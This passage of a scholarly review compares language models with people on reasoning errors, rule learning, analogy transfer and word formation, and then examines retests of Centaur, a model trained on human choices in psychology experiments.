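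Errors in the same direction are only modest evidence of shared reasoning, because an effect can only go one of two ways. Any system that has learned which statements are usually true, and lets that influence its answers, will lean towards believable conclusions. Lampinen and colleagues also found that, even among arguments of the same kind, the models tended to do better on the ones that people found easier. Converted into a correlation, this result is roughly 0.26, so the similarity is real but small. The models also tended to be more confident on problems that people answered quickly.

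The hardest of their tasks was the Wason selection task. Four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, show, for example, D, F, 3 and 7. The task is to choose which cards to turn over to check the rule that a card with a D has a 3 on its back. The correct choice is D and 7, because only a D without a 3 can break the rule. People often choose D and 3, the two cards named in the rule. They find the puzzle easier when the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21, and the cards show "beer", "soda", "25" and "16".

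The models were also better with realistic rules than with arbitrary ones, although for two of them the difference was only marginally significant. But their mistakes differed from people's. Lampinen and colleagues required everyone to choose exactly two cards, which leaves one correct pair and five wrong ones. People favoured the pair that matched the rule, and they surprisingly often chose both letters or both numbers. The models made these mistakes less often and more often combined F with a number. They also chose the correct pair more often than people did.

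The models reproduced the content effect without reproducing the errors behind it. Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge that this may mean people and models arrive at their answers differently. They also caution that they had adjusted the models' probabilities for how likely each answer was to begin with, and that some of the models' errors looked more human without this adjustment. People had also clicked on the cards one at a time and could change their minds, while a model had to give both cards at once.

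### Do abler models make more human errors?

If models learned human reasoning from text, we might expect better models to make more of the mistakes people make. *Humans in Humans Out* (2023), by Koralus and Wang-Maścianica, found some support for this in OpenAI's models. It relied on the erotetic theory of reasoning, which holds that people treat information as questions and answers. Suppose a hand contains either an ace and a queen, or a king and a jack, and you learn that it contains an ace. According to the theory, people take the first statement as a question about which hand it is and the second as the answer, so they conclude that it also contains a queen. This doesn't follow, because the hand could contain a king, a jack and an ace.

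*Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (Richardson, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea on 38 models. A program based on the theory generated 383 problems and predicted a fallacy for each, meaning a specific conclusion that does not follow. The researchers set the problems in invented contexts, such as an alchemist's notes on "cosmic dust", so that the models were unlikely to have seen them. They then asked each model what, if anything, followed, and calculated the share of its wrong answers that were the predicted fallacy.

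This share was higher for models that ranked higher on Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. The rank correlation was 0.36, which is statistically significant but leaves most of the variation between models unexplained. Accuracy averaged 41% and was unrelated to the ranking. Higher-ranked models also did not commit significantly more fallacies in total.

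"Human-like" here means "as the theory predicts", since no people were tested on these 383 problems. The theory has predicted people's answers well on similar problems. For example, 60% of people drew the predicted wrong conclusion in one card puzzle. But a model could match the theory where people would not, or make a human mistake that the theory does not predict. Richardson and colleagues do not claim that their results show shared mechanisms.

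Their second experiment provides stronger evidence. The erotetic theory implies that the order of the premises matters. If you first learn that there is an ace, you have no open question for it to answer, so you are less likely to discard the hand with the king and the jack. When the researchers reversed the premises, the models corrected many of their fallacies, including 46% of those by the top-ranked model. The effect was significant for most of the models. People's conclusions also depend on the order of premises. The appeal of the conclusion cannot fully explain this effect, because the conclusion is the same in both orders. But the order of a text can affect a language model's output for many reasons, and the erotetic theory is only one possible explanation.

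The trend may not continue as models improve. The newest models in the study date from spring 2025, and Hagendorff and colleagues had already found a similar trend that later reversed. On their trick sums, the earliest OpenAI models gave mostly atypical answers. The tempting mistake made up under 5% of those models' answers, 21% for a mid-sized version of GPT-3, and between 70% and 90% for the largest versions. Errors seemed to become more human as models grew, but the tempting mistake was much rarer in ChatGPT-3.5 and disappeared in ChatGPT-4.

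The same happened with questions that contain a false assumption, such as "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?", where the name should be Noah. People gave the tempting answer 64% of the time, fairly close to the largest GPT-3 model's 72%. ChatGPT-4 identified the false assumption in 88% of the questions.

One explanation is that the ChatGPT models usually wrote out their reasoning before answering. But this can't fully explain the result, because ChatGPT-4 still got 88% of the sums right when the researchers told it to give only a short answer. Hagendorff and colleagues suggest that its training data may have included enough similar problems. In their tests, seven solved examples of the problem about bats filling a cave were enough to raise GPT-3's accuracy on problems of this type from 12% to 92%. But the answer to every such problem is the total time minus one unit,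 so GPT-3 may only have learned to subtract one.

These results are now out of date, but they show that an error shared with people can appear in one generation of models and disappear in the next. They also show a practical limit of the method, which has little to compare when a model makes almost no errors.

### Where shared errors come from

The calculation at the start of this section assumed that wrong options are equally tempting. If one of the four instead attracts 70% of wrong answers from any solver, whatever its mechanism, and the others attract 10% each, two unrelated solvers who both err will choose the same option 52% of the time. The likelihood ratio drops from 4 to 1.9, and three matches raise the prior of 20% to 64% instead of 94%. Test writers try to make distractors tempting, so 64% is probably closer to the result for most real tests.

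In the bat problem, a person might answer "30 days" by halving 60, while a model might give the same answer because "half" and "60" often occur near "30" in text. A researcher can estimate how much of a match comes only from how tempting the wrong answers are by running a system whose mechanism is known. For instance, a program that always chose the option most closely associated with "chicken" would share some of the children's errors. Only agreement beyond that level would suggest that a model has more in common with the children than a habit of association.

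Human errors are also in the training text. New items, like those used by Lampinen and colleagues and by Richardson and colleagues, keep a model from repeating a memorised answer, but it may still have learned the general pattern of the mistake, for example that writers tend to accept arguments with believable conclusions.

Lampinen and colleagues reasonably reply that people may have acquired their errors in much the same way. Children learn a great deal by imitating others, and may pick up habits of argument as they do. People and models could also arrive at the same error without copying it. Most of what people encounter is familiar and believable, so relying on what they already believe usually helps them draw correct conclusions. Most of the text in a model's training data is believable too, so the same reliance helps it predict the next word. The content effect would then be a side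 effect of a useful habit in both cases.

If this is right, a shared error can show that people and models learned from similar material under similar pressures. That would count against theories that explain content effects by something specific to humans, such as an evolved ability to detect people who break social rules. But it would not show that people and models go through the same steps. A person might work out the logic and then override it, while a model might never represent the logic at all, and both would accept the argument about students and essays. Some researchers look inside models for parts that respond to a problem's content, and others test whether a solver can carry an analogy over to unfamiliar symbols.

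Lampinen and colleagues propose testing where the errors come from by training models on deliberately altered data. A researcher could, for example, remove as many fallacious arguments as possible from the training text while leaving ordinary true statements in place. If the content effect survived, copying would be a poor explanation of it. They also suggest training on about as much language as a person encounters. If a model made human errors only after training on far more text than any person could read, its errors would be weak evidence about how people come to make theirs.

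## Comparing how models and people learn and transfer what they learn

Two learners can give the same answers after learning in different ways. Suppose one pupil has memorised the times tables up to 12, while another works out each product by repeated addition. Both may get full marks on the tables, but they will have made different mistakes while learning, and only the second can work out 13 × 7. Researchers can look for both kinds of difference between models and people by comparing their mistakes trial by trial and by testing transfer, which means applying what was learned on one kind of material to unfamiliar material with the same structure.

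### What counts as learning in a language model

"Learning" can refer to three processes in a language model. Pretraining, the long first stage, adjusts the model's internal numbers using text. Fine-tuning adjusts them further using a much smaller set of examples. In-context learning leaves them unchanged; the examples are in the prompt and affect the answer only while they stay there.

| Process | What changes | Material | How long it lasts | Nearest human counterpart |
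|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | All the internal numbers | Trillions of tokens | Permanently | Growing up |
| Fine-tuning | Some or all of the internal numbers | From a handful of examples to many thousands | Permanently | Lasting memory of a lesson |
| In-context learning | Only the prompt | Whatever fits in the prompt | Until the prompt ends | Keeping recent trials in mind |

None of these counterparts is very close. A model gains most of its abilities in pretraining, as a person does in childhood, but children also learn by seeing, hearing and handling things. A participant's hour in the laboratory resembles both of the other processes, because the participant keeps the last few trials in mind and also forms memories that outlast the session.

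Han and McClelland (2025), in *Humans learn proactively in ways that language models don't*, compared how people learn with fine-tuning and in-context learning in language models. Participants learned an invented ranking of five famous Americans by chess skill, for example Lincoln, Einstein, Kennedy, Presley and Roosevelt. They judged statements about neighbours in the ranking as true or false and were told the correct answer each time. Each pair of names always appeared in the same order. The test added statements with the names reversed and statements about people further apart in the ranking, such as Lincoln and Kennedy.

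Three open models with about 70 billion parameters learned the training statements perfectly through fine-tuning but scored no better than chance on reversed statements. Over the whole test, they were right 79% of the time when the ranking put Einstein above Presley, as most people would expect, and 73% when it put Presley above Einstein. People scored 90% and 86%. But they remembered the training statements less well than the models did, so a comparison at the end of training would have put the models ahead.

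The same models did better with the training statements in the prompt than after fine-tuning, but they still did worse than people. Han and McClelland attribute this gap with people to what people did with the statements. Just over half of the participants reported putting all five names in order while learning. People who used such a ranking answered faster and were about ten percentage points more accurate in the test than those who did not. One of the models had not formed a ranking unprompted, but it was almost always right when the researchers gave it the finished ranking as a list.

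The comparison slightly favours people, because the researchers excluded 18 of the 72 participants for not learning the training statements well enough. Han and McClelland also conclude that prior expectations influenced the models more than people. The evidence for this is weak for the fine-tuned models, since the unexpected ranking lowered their scores by about six points overall and people's by about five. People took ten rounds to pass 90% on the training statements and fine-tuning took 35, but these speeds are hard to compare because a researcher can speed up fine-tuning by changing a setting.

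### Learning what "wudsy" means

In *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025) followed learners from the first example to the last, using a task that Steven Piantadosi and colleagues published in 2016. Participants see a set of one to five shapes of different sizes and colours and mark the ones they think are "wudsy", without being told what the word means. They then see the correct answers and move on to the next set, for 25 sets in all. About 22 people worked through each list of sets.

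The word had 112 possible meanings. For 34 of them, whether the word applies to an object depends only on that object's features, as in "blue or small". For the other 78, it can also depend on the rest of the set, as in "the only blue circle".

The best existing account of people's answers was a Bayesian language-of-thought model. It combines logical building blocks such as "and", "not" and "every" into candidate rules, then gives each rule a probability based on how short it is and how well it explains the labels so far. Its designers know exactly how it arrives at an answer, which is not true of a language model.

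In the first experiment, Loo and colleagues described the objects to ten language models in words, such as "medium blue rectangle". The prompt contained the correct labels for all earlier sets, so the models had to learn in context. Over the last quarter of each list, people and Google's Gemma-7B each labelled 84% of objects correctly, and GPT-4 labelled 81%. GPT-4 did better than people on the simpler rules (99% against 93%) and worse on the other rules (74% against 79%).

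In the second experiment, GPT-4 had to state its rule each time before it labelled the next set. Loo and colleagues compared GPT-4's final rules with the Bayesian model's most probable rules. The table shows five examples, with the share of known labels that each rule explains.

| True meaning | GPT-4's rule | Labels explained | Bayesian model's rule | Labels explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle or blue | Blue, or a yellow or green circle | 100% | Circle or blue | 100% |
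| The only blue circle in the set | Small blue circle | 98% | Larger than itself | 97% |
| If a circle, then blue | Rectangle or triangle | 93% | Not a circle | 93% |
| Blue or small | Small triangle or rectangle | 70% | Blue or small | 100% |
| Same colour as all others of its shape | Blue, or a triangle, or a green circle, or a yellow rectangle | 58% | No object has its shape but a different colour | 100% |

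The second row shows that a good fit can reveal little. The Bayesian model's rule requires an object to be larger than itself, so it implies that no object is ever wudsy. It still matches 97% of the labels because wudsy objects were rare. GPT-4's rule picks out small blue circles and matches about as many.

GPT-4 tended to combine features of objects that had been wudsy before. Its final rule was logically equivalent to the true one for 44% of the simpler meanings, compared with 82% for the Bayesian model. For the other 78 meanings, GPT-4 never found an equivalent rule, and none of its final rules referred to the other objects in the set.

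Loo and colleagues found that GPT-4's labels agreed with its stated rules about 96% of the time, and inferred that both came from the same internal representation. But the rule was already in the text when GPT-4 produced the labels, so the rule may have influenced the labels. Having to state a rule also lowered GPT-4's accuracy on the simpler meanings from 99% to 93%, so GPT-4 may have labelled objects differently when it wasn't asked for a rule.

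The third experiment compared learning curves. The researchers fine-tuned Gemma-7B on people's responses to a separate set of lists, since Piantadosi and colleagues had also fitted the Bayesian model to human data. The tuned model still had to work out each meaning from examples in the prompt. The researchers then correlated the share of people who called each object wudsy with the probability that Gemma gave to that label. Gemma explained 85% of the variance in human responses to new lists and fitted people better than the Bayesian model did. Its accuracy often dropped at the same objects as people's, typically ones that ruled out the most plausible meaning so far.

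Gemma failed to learn some meanings that people and the Bayesian model both learned, such as "same colour as another object". But when Gemma did learn a meaning, its learning curve usually resembled the human one, while the Bayesian model's curve often differed even when it succeeded. The human curves are averages over about 22 people, so they may not show how any one person learned.

Fine-tuning on people's responses accounted for much of the fit. When the researchers tuned Gemma on the correct labels instead, it was right 93% of the time over the last quarter of each list but explained only 58% of the variance in human responses. In the fourth experiment, they left 20 of the meanings out of the tuning, and the fit on those 20 was about as good as before. Tuning did not help with two meanings that involved the majority or minority colour, an idea absent from the other 112. Gemma therefore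 learned more than how to handle each meaning separately, but what it learned carried over only to new combinations of familiar parts.

Loo and colleagues propose that language models may embody a new theory of how people reason with logical concepts. A network with no built-in logic fitted people's responses at least as well as the best symbolic model, and the stated rules suggest that the network is not just that model in another form. People may also string features together instead of looking for the shortest rule, which would explain why the Bayesian model fits their responses less well on the harder meanings. Piantadosi and colleagues asked participants for their rules, but the descriptions were too vague to settle the question.

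The proposal is worth testing, but the close fit can't establish it. Before this study, the reason for thinking that people build rules as the Bayesian model does was that model's good fit. If a good fit showed a shared mechanism, people would both prefer short formulas and string together long ones, so at least one of the two models must fit people well for some other reason. The evidence about language models also comes from two systems, GPT-4, which stated the rules, and the tuned Gemma, which matched the learning curves. Loo and colleagues accept that they cannot tell whether the building blocks, the way of searching for rules, or both differ from the Bayesian model's, and they recommend looking inside the models.

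### From the alphabet to unfamiliar symbols

Even a model that matches people throughout learning may have learned something that works only on familiar material. Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2026) tested this with letter puzzles in *Can Large Language Models Generalize Analogy Solving Like Children Can?* For example, if "a b" changes to "a c", what should "g h" change to? Most people move the last letter on by one and answer "g i". The researchers gave these puzzles to 42 children aged seven to nine, 62 adults and four language models, first in the Latin alphabet, then in the Greek alphabet and then in an invented one that began "* @ % !". The list of letters or symbols was always available. The table shows the share of correct answers.

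| | Latin | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88% | 91% | 89% |
| Children | 62% | 66% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 63% | 48% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79% | 74% | 27% |
| Claude 3.5 | 68% | 62% | 46% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 60% | 39% | 14% |

Testing only the Latin alphabet would have shown GPT-4o to be very close to adults and Gemma very close to children, but both matches disappeared with the symbols. The children did about equally well with all three alphabets, so they had apparently learned something that did not depend on knowing the letters.

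The models also made a kind of mistake that no child or adult made. If "a b" changes to "a c c", the expected answer for "g h" is "g i i", but in 5% to 21% of their answers the models copied the last two letters literally, giving answers such as "g c c".

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) had earlier tested adults and GPT models on similar puzzles with shuffled and invented alphabets. Accuracy fell sharply for the models but not for people. Lewis and Mitchell took this as evidence against the conclusion of *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* that GPT-3 had acquired a general ability to reason by analogy.

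Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that a shuffled alphabet also tests counting. To find the letter after "k" in an unfamiliar order, a solver has to locate "k" in the list, and language models were known to count badly. When Webb and colleagues let GPT-4 write and run its own code, it used the code to look up the letters' positions and did about as well as people. Many of its mistakes followed a valid alternative rule, as people's often do. As in Firestone's example of babies who drop their toys, a system can fail a test because of a demand unrelated to the ability being tested.

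But the prompt for the version without code also told GPT-4 to give only the answer, whereas GPT-4 usually wrote out its reasoning at length in the version with code, which may have helped by itself.

Stevenson and colleagues, who include Mitchell, tested the counting explanation by asking models which letter or symbol came one or two places before or after another. Llama did badly with the symbols, so the explanation may be right for that model. Claude answered well in all three alphabets, yet its score on the puzzles fell from 68% to 46%. Stevenson and colleagues add that solving the puzzles by writing code is very different from what children do, and Webb and colleagues agree that it is not a human-like solution. Their reply is a good defence of GPT-4's ability, but it does not show that GPT-4 solves analogies as people do.

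Some newer models no longer have the same difficulty. In *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, Long, Xu and Parhi (2026) gave five newer models the shuffled-alphabet problems that Webb and colleagues had used. GPT-5.4 solved 99% of the easier set and 97% of the harder set, in which letters had to move by two places, while GLM-5.3 solved only 59% and 30%. Webb and colleagues' human participants had solved about 52% of the harder set. All the problems use one shuffled alphabet that has been public for years, so some of the models may have encountered it in training.

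Newer models also write out intermediate steps, whereas Stevenson and colleagues limited answers to ten tokens, so the 2024 failures do not show that language models cannot transfer a rule to new symbols. The earlier models' human-like scores on the ordinary alphabet did, however, depend on its familiarity in a way that children's scores did not. GPT-5.4 differs from people in the opposite direction, as it is far more accurate than they are on the harder problems.

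### Verbs and adjectives that do not exist

Linguists have long tested transfer with invented words. A speaker who has never heard the verb "scride" can still form its past tense, and may choose "scrided", "scrode" or "scrid". The share of people who choose each form is a response proportion, so the usual statistics apply.

Kirov and Cotterell (2018), in *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory*, trained a small neural network on English verbs and described its performance as "substantially human-like". Corkery, Matusevych and Goldwater (2019), in *Are we there yet?*, trained the same kind of network 20 times from different random starting values. Every network learned the past tenses of the real verbs almost perfectly. But on invented verbs, the rank correlation with people's choices ranged from 0.15 to 0.56 for regular forms and from 0.23 to 0.41 for irregular ones. Kirov and Cotterell's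 correlations, from a single network, were near the top of these ranges.

Part of the variation between seeds comes from the measure. The networks usually gave one past-tense form more than 98% of the probability, so tiny differences determined how the verbs ranked. A measure based on each network's five most probable forms also varied between seeds, but less widely.

Corkery and colleagues then treated each of 50 networks as a participant and pooled their answers. The correlation with people's responses was 0.45 for regular forms but only 0.19 for irregular ones. An older model by Adam Albright and Bruce Hayes, which uses explicit rules, fitted people's responses better on six of eight measures.

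Few developers could afford to train a large language model 20 times, so researchers normally test a single trained copy. Its correlation with human responses may depend partly on the random seed used in training, and nobody knows how much.

Invented words can also help identify a mechanism, if rival mechanisms predict different answers. Hofmann, Weissweiler and colleagues (2024), in *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models*, studied how GPT-J, an open model from 2021, turns adjectives into nouns with "-ity" or "-ness". They compared it with two simpler models fitted to GPT-J's training text. One, Albright and Hayes's model, extracts rules. The other stores examples and picks the ending used by the most similar known words.

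For invented adjectives ending in "-able" or "-ish", the simpler rule-based and example-based models made identical predictions, so these words could not show whether GPT-J was using rules. Both models agreed with GPT-J on 89% of the "-able" words and nearly 100% of the "-ish" words. Real adjectives ending in "-ive" and "-ous" take both endings. On invented ones, the best version of the example-based model agreed with GPT-J more often (69% for "-ive" and 70% for "-ous") than the best version of the rule-based model (66% for each).

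That advantage is small, and for "-ive" it was not statistically significant. Word frequency provides stronger evidence. If GPT-J added "-ness" to every adjective ending in "-ish", it should be equally confident about common and rare nouns. It was more confident about the common ones, even in the most regular groups, which suggests that it relied on stored examples.

People also seem to form such nouns by analogy, but they count the examples differently from GPT-J. When 22 English speakers chose endings for the same invented words, a version of the example-based model that counted each known word once best predicted their choices. GPT-J behaved more like a version that counted every occurrence. For example, it preferred "pepulativeness", probably because "manipulativeness" was so common in its training text, although more of the similar words end in "-ity".

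GPT-J agreed with the speakers' majority choice on 63% of the "-ive" words and 50% of the "-ous" words. The more advanced GPT-4 agreed on only 44% and 40%, no better than chance. "Reasoning by analogy" may therefore describe both people and GPT-J correctly but omit a difference that changes their answers. Janet Pierrehumbert, the study's senior author, suggests in Neuroscience News' *AI LLMs Learn Like Us, But Without Abstract Thought* that this difference probably helps explain why language models need so much more text than people do.

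### Matching stages of training to ages

During pretraining, developers can save copies of a model, called checkpoints. If early checkpoints answered like young children and later ones like older children, this would be better evidence of similar learning than a match between people and the final checkpoint alone.

In *DEVBENCH*, Tan, Yu and colleagues (2024) looked for such a progression in models that process both pictures and text. Their benchmark has seven tasks with human data, ranging from infants' glances to adults' judgements. In the vocabulary task, participants aged three and over heard a word such as "swordfish" and chose one of four pictures. The researchers measured how far each model's probabilities for the pictures were from the proportions of participants who chose them. For each model, they adjusted a setting equivalent to temperature to make this difference as small as possible.

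They applied this to 32 checkpoints of OpenCLIP. On the vocabulary task, early checkpoints were closest to younger children and later ones to older children and adults. Word frequency is a simpler explanation for this pattern than OpenCLIP learning words as children do. Common words are easier for almost any learner, so an early checkpoint and a young child may both know "dog" and fail on "swordfish".

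The progression did not appear in every task. On word associations, the models' similarity to people hardly changed during training, and on adults' judgements of which objects are alike, it fell. In one task, the researchers compared the models with infants aged 4 to 14 months, using how long the infants looked at each of two pictures. An untrained OpenCLIP model with random weights had a similarity score of 0.246, almost the same as the 0.251 between two halves of the infant group. The trained models scored between −0.10 and 0.14. The scores are uncertain because there were only 73 infants, but the untrained model's score clearly does not show that it developed like an infant, since it had not learned anything.

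Shah and Varma identify further problems with treating checkpoints as ages. Developers of most models do not release checkpoints, so researchers usually compare only the finished model with people. One group used Jean Piaget's theory of child development to estimate that GPT-4o had abilities similar to a 20-year-old's, but this estimate does not show whether GPT-4o ever resembled a five-year-old during training.

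An apparent progression across a model's checkpoints may come from the order of the training text. If a developer put children's books first and textbooks later, the model would probably master simple words before technical ones, however it learns. Shah and Varma nevertheless see value in training on text arranged by the age at which children learn the words. A researcher could separate the effect of text order from the effect of how the model learns by training the same model on the same text in several orders and checking which parts of the progression remain.

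Researchers also have to choose which checkpoint to compare with which age, and picking the best match can mislead them. Corkery and colleagues found that their networks agreed best with adults on invented verbs after only ten passes through the training data. At that point, the networks got 6.5% of real irregular verbs right, far fewer than an adult English speaker would.

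## Two close fits retested: Centaur and moral judgements

Researchers have retested two of the closest reported matches between language models and people. One is Centaur, a language model trained on people's choices in 160 psychology experiments, which predicts participants' next choices better than psychologists' models do. The other is a correlation of 0.95 between GPT-3.5's and people's ratings of moral scenarios. Nobody has shown that either result is wrong, but both models behaved much less like people when researchers changed the conditions.

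### Training on ten million choices

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, built Centaur from Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta. They wrote out 160 experiments as text by hand to create Psych-101, a collection of 10.7 million choices by 60,092 participants. Each document records one participant's whole session. In a slot-machine experiment, for example, the text explains the rules and then lists which machine the participant chose on each trial and how many points they won.

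They then fine-tuned Llama on these documents, counting only its errors in predicting the participants' choices. They kept Llama's original parameters fixed and trained a small set of added parameters, 0.15% as many as the original.

Binz and colleagues scored every model by its average negative log-likelihood, which is the log-likelihood with its sign reversed, divided by the number of choices. Lower scores are better, and a model that gives two options equal probability scores 0.69.

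The researchers trained Centaur on data from 90% of the participants and tested it on data from the other 10%. They also tested it on three experiments absent from the training data. The first gave a familiar game a new story, with magic carpets in place of spaceships. The second had three slot machines, a number that no slot-machine experiment in Psych-101 had used. The third consisted of logic questions based on the Law School Admission Test. The cognitive models in the table are psychologists' existing models of each task.

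| Test | Centaur | Llama | Cognitive models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar game, new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three slot machines | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logic questions | 1.65 | 1.92 | none available |

A score of 0.44 means Centaur typically gave about a 64% probability to what a person did, compared with 57% for the cognitive models. Centaur beat them in all but one of the familiar experiments.

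The comparison put the cognitive models at a disadvantage. Psychologists usually fit a cognitive model to each participant and then predict that person's remaining choices, as Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*. Binz and colleagues instead used one set of constants for everyone. For the task with three slot machines, they took the constants from an experiment with two, which helps explain the poor result of 0.98.

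The results with the new story and the third slot machine are good evidence that Centaur had learned more than the wording of its training documents. The logic result is less convincing. Questions on that admission test normally have five options. If the experiment kept all five, giving each option equal probability would score 1.61, slightly better than Centaur.

### Centaur in the role of a participant

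All these scores measure predictive fit, which is how well a model predicts a person's next choice from their earlier ones. In a self-run simulation, the model makes its own choice, gets feedback on it and continues from there. Binz and colleagues call this a much stronger test and ran it on three experiments.

In the horizon task, participants make four instructed choices between two slot machines and then either one or six free choices. People with six free choices are more willing to try the machine they know less about, because they can still use what they learn. Centaur averaged a reward of 54.1, close to the human average of 52.8, and explored to a similar degree.

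In the two-step task, a participant picks one of two spaceships. Each ship usually flies to its own planet but goes to the other one 30% of the time. There the participant asks one of two aliens for treasure. Suppose ship V makes a rare trip to the other ship's planet, and the alien there hands over treasure. A model-free learner repeats rewarded choices and so picks V again. A model-based learner considers where the ships usually go and picks the other one. Some people learn in one of these ways, and others mix the two. Centaur's runs showed the same variety, so it was not just imitating an average participant.

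In the third experiment, participants predicted another player's choices in four economic games. The player was either a person or an artificial agent with matched statistics. Centaur was right 64% of the time about people and 35% about artificial agents. The original participants had also done worse with the artificial agents.

Binz and colleagues count this failure as evidence that Centaur is human-like. It does suggest that Centaur expects others to act as people do, but almost any learner could pick up that expectation from training on ten million human choices, so the result reveals little about the mechanism.

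The researchers also compared Centaur with people on measures other than choices. People tend to respond more slowly when they are less certain. A statistical model based on Centaur's uncertainty about each choice explained 87% of the variance in response times, against 77% for one based on the cognitive models. The preprint, *Centaur* (2024), describes the analysis without logarithms and gives 58% and 38%, so the figures depend heavily on how the response times are scaled. Da Pelo and colleagues add that Centaur's uncertainty comes from the same probabilities that training fitted to human choices, so it is not independent evidence about how people think.

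Centaur's internal states also predicted brain activity during the two-step task better than Llama's did. For brain activity recorded while people read sentences, the advantage was only 0.007 in correlation. Da Pelo and colleagues had general-purpose models write out predictions of activity in 14 brain regions after seeing one example, and report that these predictions can also be highly similar to human recordings. The example showed the models roughly which regions were more active, so their success mainly shows that a high correlation of this kind is easy to get.

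### Taking away the task

If Centaur predicts choices by working out what a task requires, it should do badly when the task is missing. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested this on the four tasks where Centaur had fitted people best. In one of them, participants learn which trees grow well in each of two gardens, pressing I to plant a tree and J to reject it. Liu and Ding changed the text in three ways:

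- **No instructions**: They deleted the explanation of the task but kept the record of each trial, including the trees and the points.
- **Misleading instruction**: They replaced the explanation with an order to output J after every double opening angle bracket, whatever else the text contained. In Centaur's format this bracket comes before every choice, so a model that obeyed would always choose J.
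- **Choices only**: They deleted everything except the participant's choices, leaving a string of key presses.

With no instructions or a misleading instruction, Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the cognitive models on all four tasks. With only the choices left, it beat them on two. It did best with the original text on every task, so its predictions did depend on the missing information.

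The misleading instruction concerned the letter J, and Liu and Ding measured how much probability Centaur gave to people's actual choices, right or wrong. Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* instead gives the instruction as "Please choose option A" and says that Centaur kept choosing the correct answers.

Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur does not truly understand instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues. The misleading instruction is fairly weak evidence for this, because Centaur's task is to predict what a participant did, and the trial record clearly shows that the participant did not press J every time. A person asked to predict the next press would also start ignoring the instruction after a few trials. Having Centaur generate its own choices from the first trial would have tested more directly whether it follows instructions.

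The version with no instructions has a similar weakness. A record that mentions trees, gardens and lost points gives away much of the task.

The results from the choices alone are stronger evidence, because a string of I's and J's contains no information about trees. Centaur must have used patterns in the choices, such as a tendency to repeat or alternate. The result also counts against the cognitive models, which had the full details of each task but still did worse than Centaur on two of the four. However, Centaur started with an unusually large lead on these tasks, so it might have lost its lead on others.

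Xie and Zhu ran a related test in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*. They separated information about the task from the history of choices and found that Centaur could beat the cognitive models without any task information. On other tasks, it did worse than they did when the earlier choices were removed. They conclude that much of Centaur's advantage comes from how each human choice depends on the previous one.

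An analysis by Binz and colleagues supports the same conclusion. For two experiments, one on gambles and one on choosing between rewards now or later, they used how consistently people answered to estimate a ceiling on how well a model could predict their choices. Centaur scored well above this ceiling when it was given the earlier choices, because such estimates ignore links between one choice and the next. When Centaur had to predict each choice separately, it only matched the cognitive models and reached about half of the ceiling.

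A forecaster can reasonably use a person's earlier choices, since someone who has turned down five risky gambles will probably turn down a sixth. But predicting the sixth refusal accurately doesn't explain why the person turned down the first five.

### Forecasting without adapting

A simple example, which Namazova and colleagues take from a 2017 paper by Palminteri, Wyart and Koechlin, shows how far predictive fit and self-run simulation can diverge. A person chooses between two slot machines over 100 trials. The first pays out 80% of the time and the second 20%, and the odds swap after trial 50. Suppose the person picks the first machine up to trial 55, notices the change, and picks the second from then on.

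A repetition model ignores rewards and simply repeats the last choice with a fixed probability, say 98/99. Given the person's real choices, it makes the right forecast on 98 of the 99 trials after the first and misses only the switch. Its average negative log-likelihood is

$$-\left(\tfrac{98}{99}\ln\tfrac{98}{99}+\tfrac{1}{99}\ln\tfrac{1}{99}\right)\approx 0.06$$

which corresponds to a typical probability of about 95% for the person's choices.

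When the same model plays alone, it picks its first machine at random. In 37% of runs it never switches, and in the rest it switches at moments unrelated to the rewards, so averaged over many runs it picks each machine half the time throughout. It predicts the person's choices well only because it is corrected with the person's real choice after every trial. By trial 57 it predicts the second machine because the person has already found it.

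Namazova and colleagues tested Centaur both ways on three tasks: a reversal task with slot machines like those just described, the horizon task, and the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test. In the card test, participants match cards by colour, shape or number and have to notice when the hidden rule changes.

| Task | Comparison data | Centaur's forecasts | Centaur playing alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal | 32 simulated learners | Better than Llama's | Weak reversal, and none in some runs |
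| Horizon | 31 people | About as good as the cognitive model's | No effect of the number of choices left |
| Card sorting | 375 students | Worse than the cognitive model's | Less accurate than people, with more errors of two kinds |

Namazova and colleagues generated the comparison data for the reversal task with a standard learning model, in which each outcome shifts a machine's estimated value by a fixed fraction of the difference between the reward received and the reward expected. Their finding that Llama's behaviour resembled the data more closely than Centaur's did is therefore about resemblance to that model, not to people. Centaur's failure still counts against it, because people and animals normally change their choices within several trials of a reversal, while some of Centaur's runs stayed with the first machine throughout and others switched between the two seemingly at random.

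The horizon result conflicts with the one Binz and colleagues report. They compared total rewards and a measure of exploration, whereas Namazova and colleagues measured how often Centaur picked the better machine and how this changed with the number of choices left. A model could earn a human-like total without showing the human pattern across trials. Namazova and colleagues' analysis is closer to what the experiment was designed to detect, but 31 people is a small sample, and the disagreement about exploration is unresolved.

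In the card test, Centaur often kept to a rule after feedback that it was wrong, and often abandoned a rule after feedback that it was right. People make both mistakes, but much less often. The cognitive model had an advantage because the researchers fitted it to other students' responses on the same test, while Centaur had not trained on the test. But psychologists who want to simulate new experiments need a model that can handle unfamiliar tasks.

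### Memory without human limits

Bowers, who had earlier criticised claims about neural networks and human vision, made a broader case against Centaur with colleagues in *Centaur: A model without a theory* (2025). They argue that Binz and colleagues did not test Centaur severely, that it lacks basic human limits and that good predictions are not an explanation.

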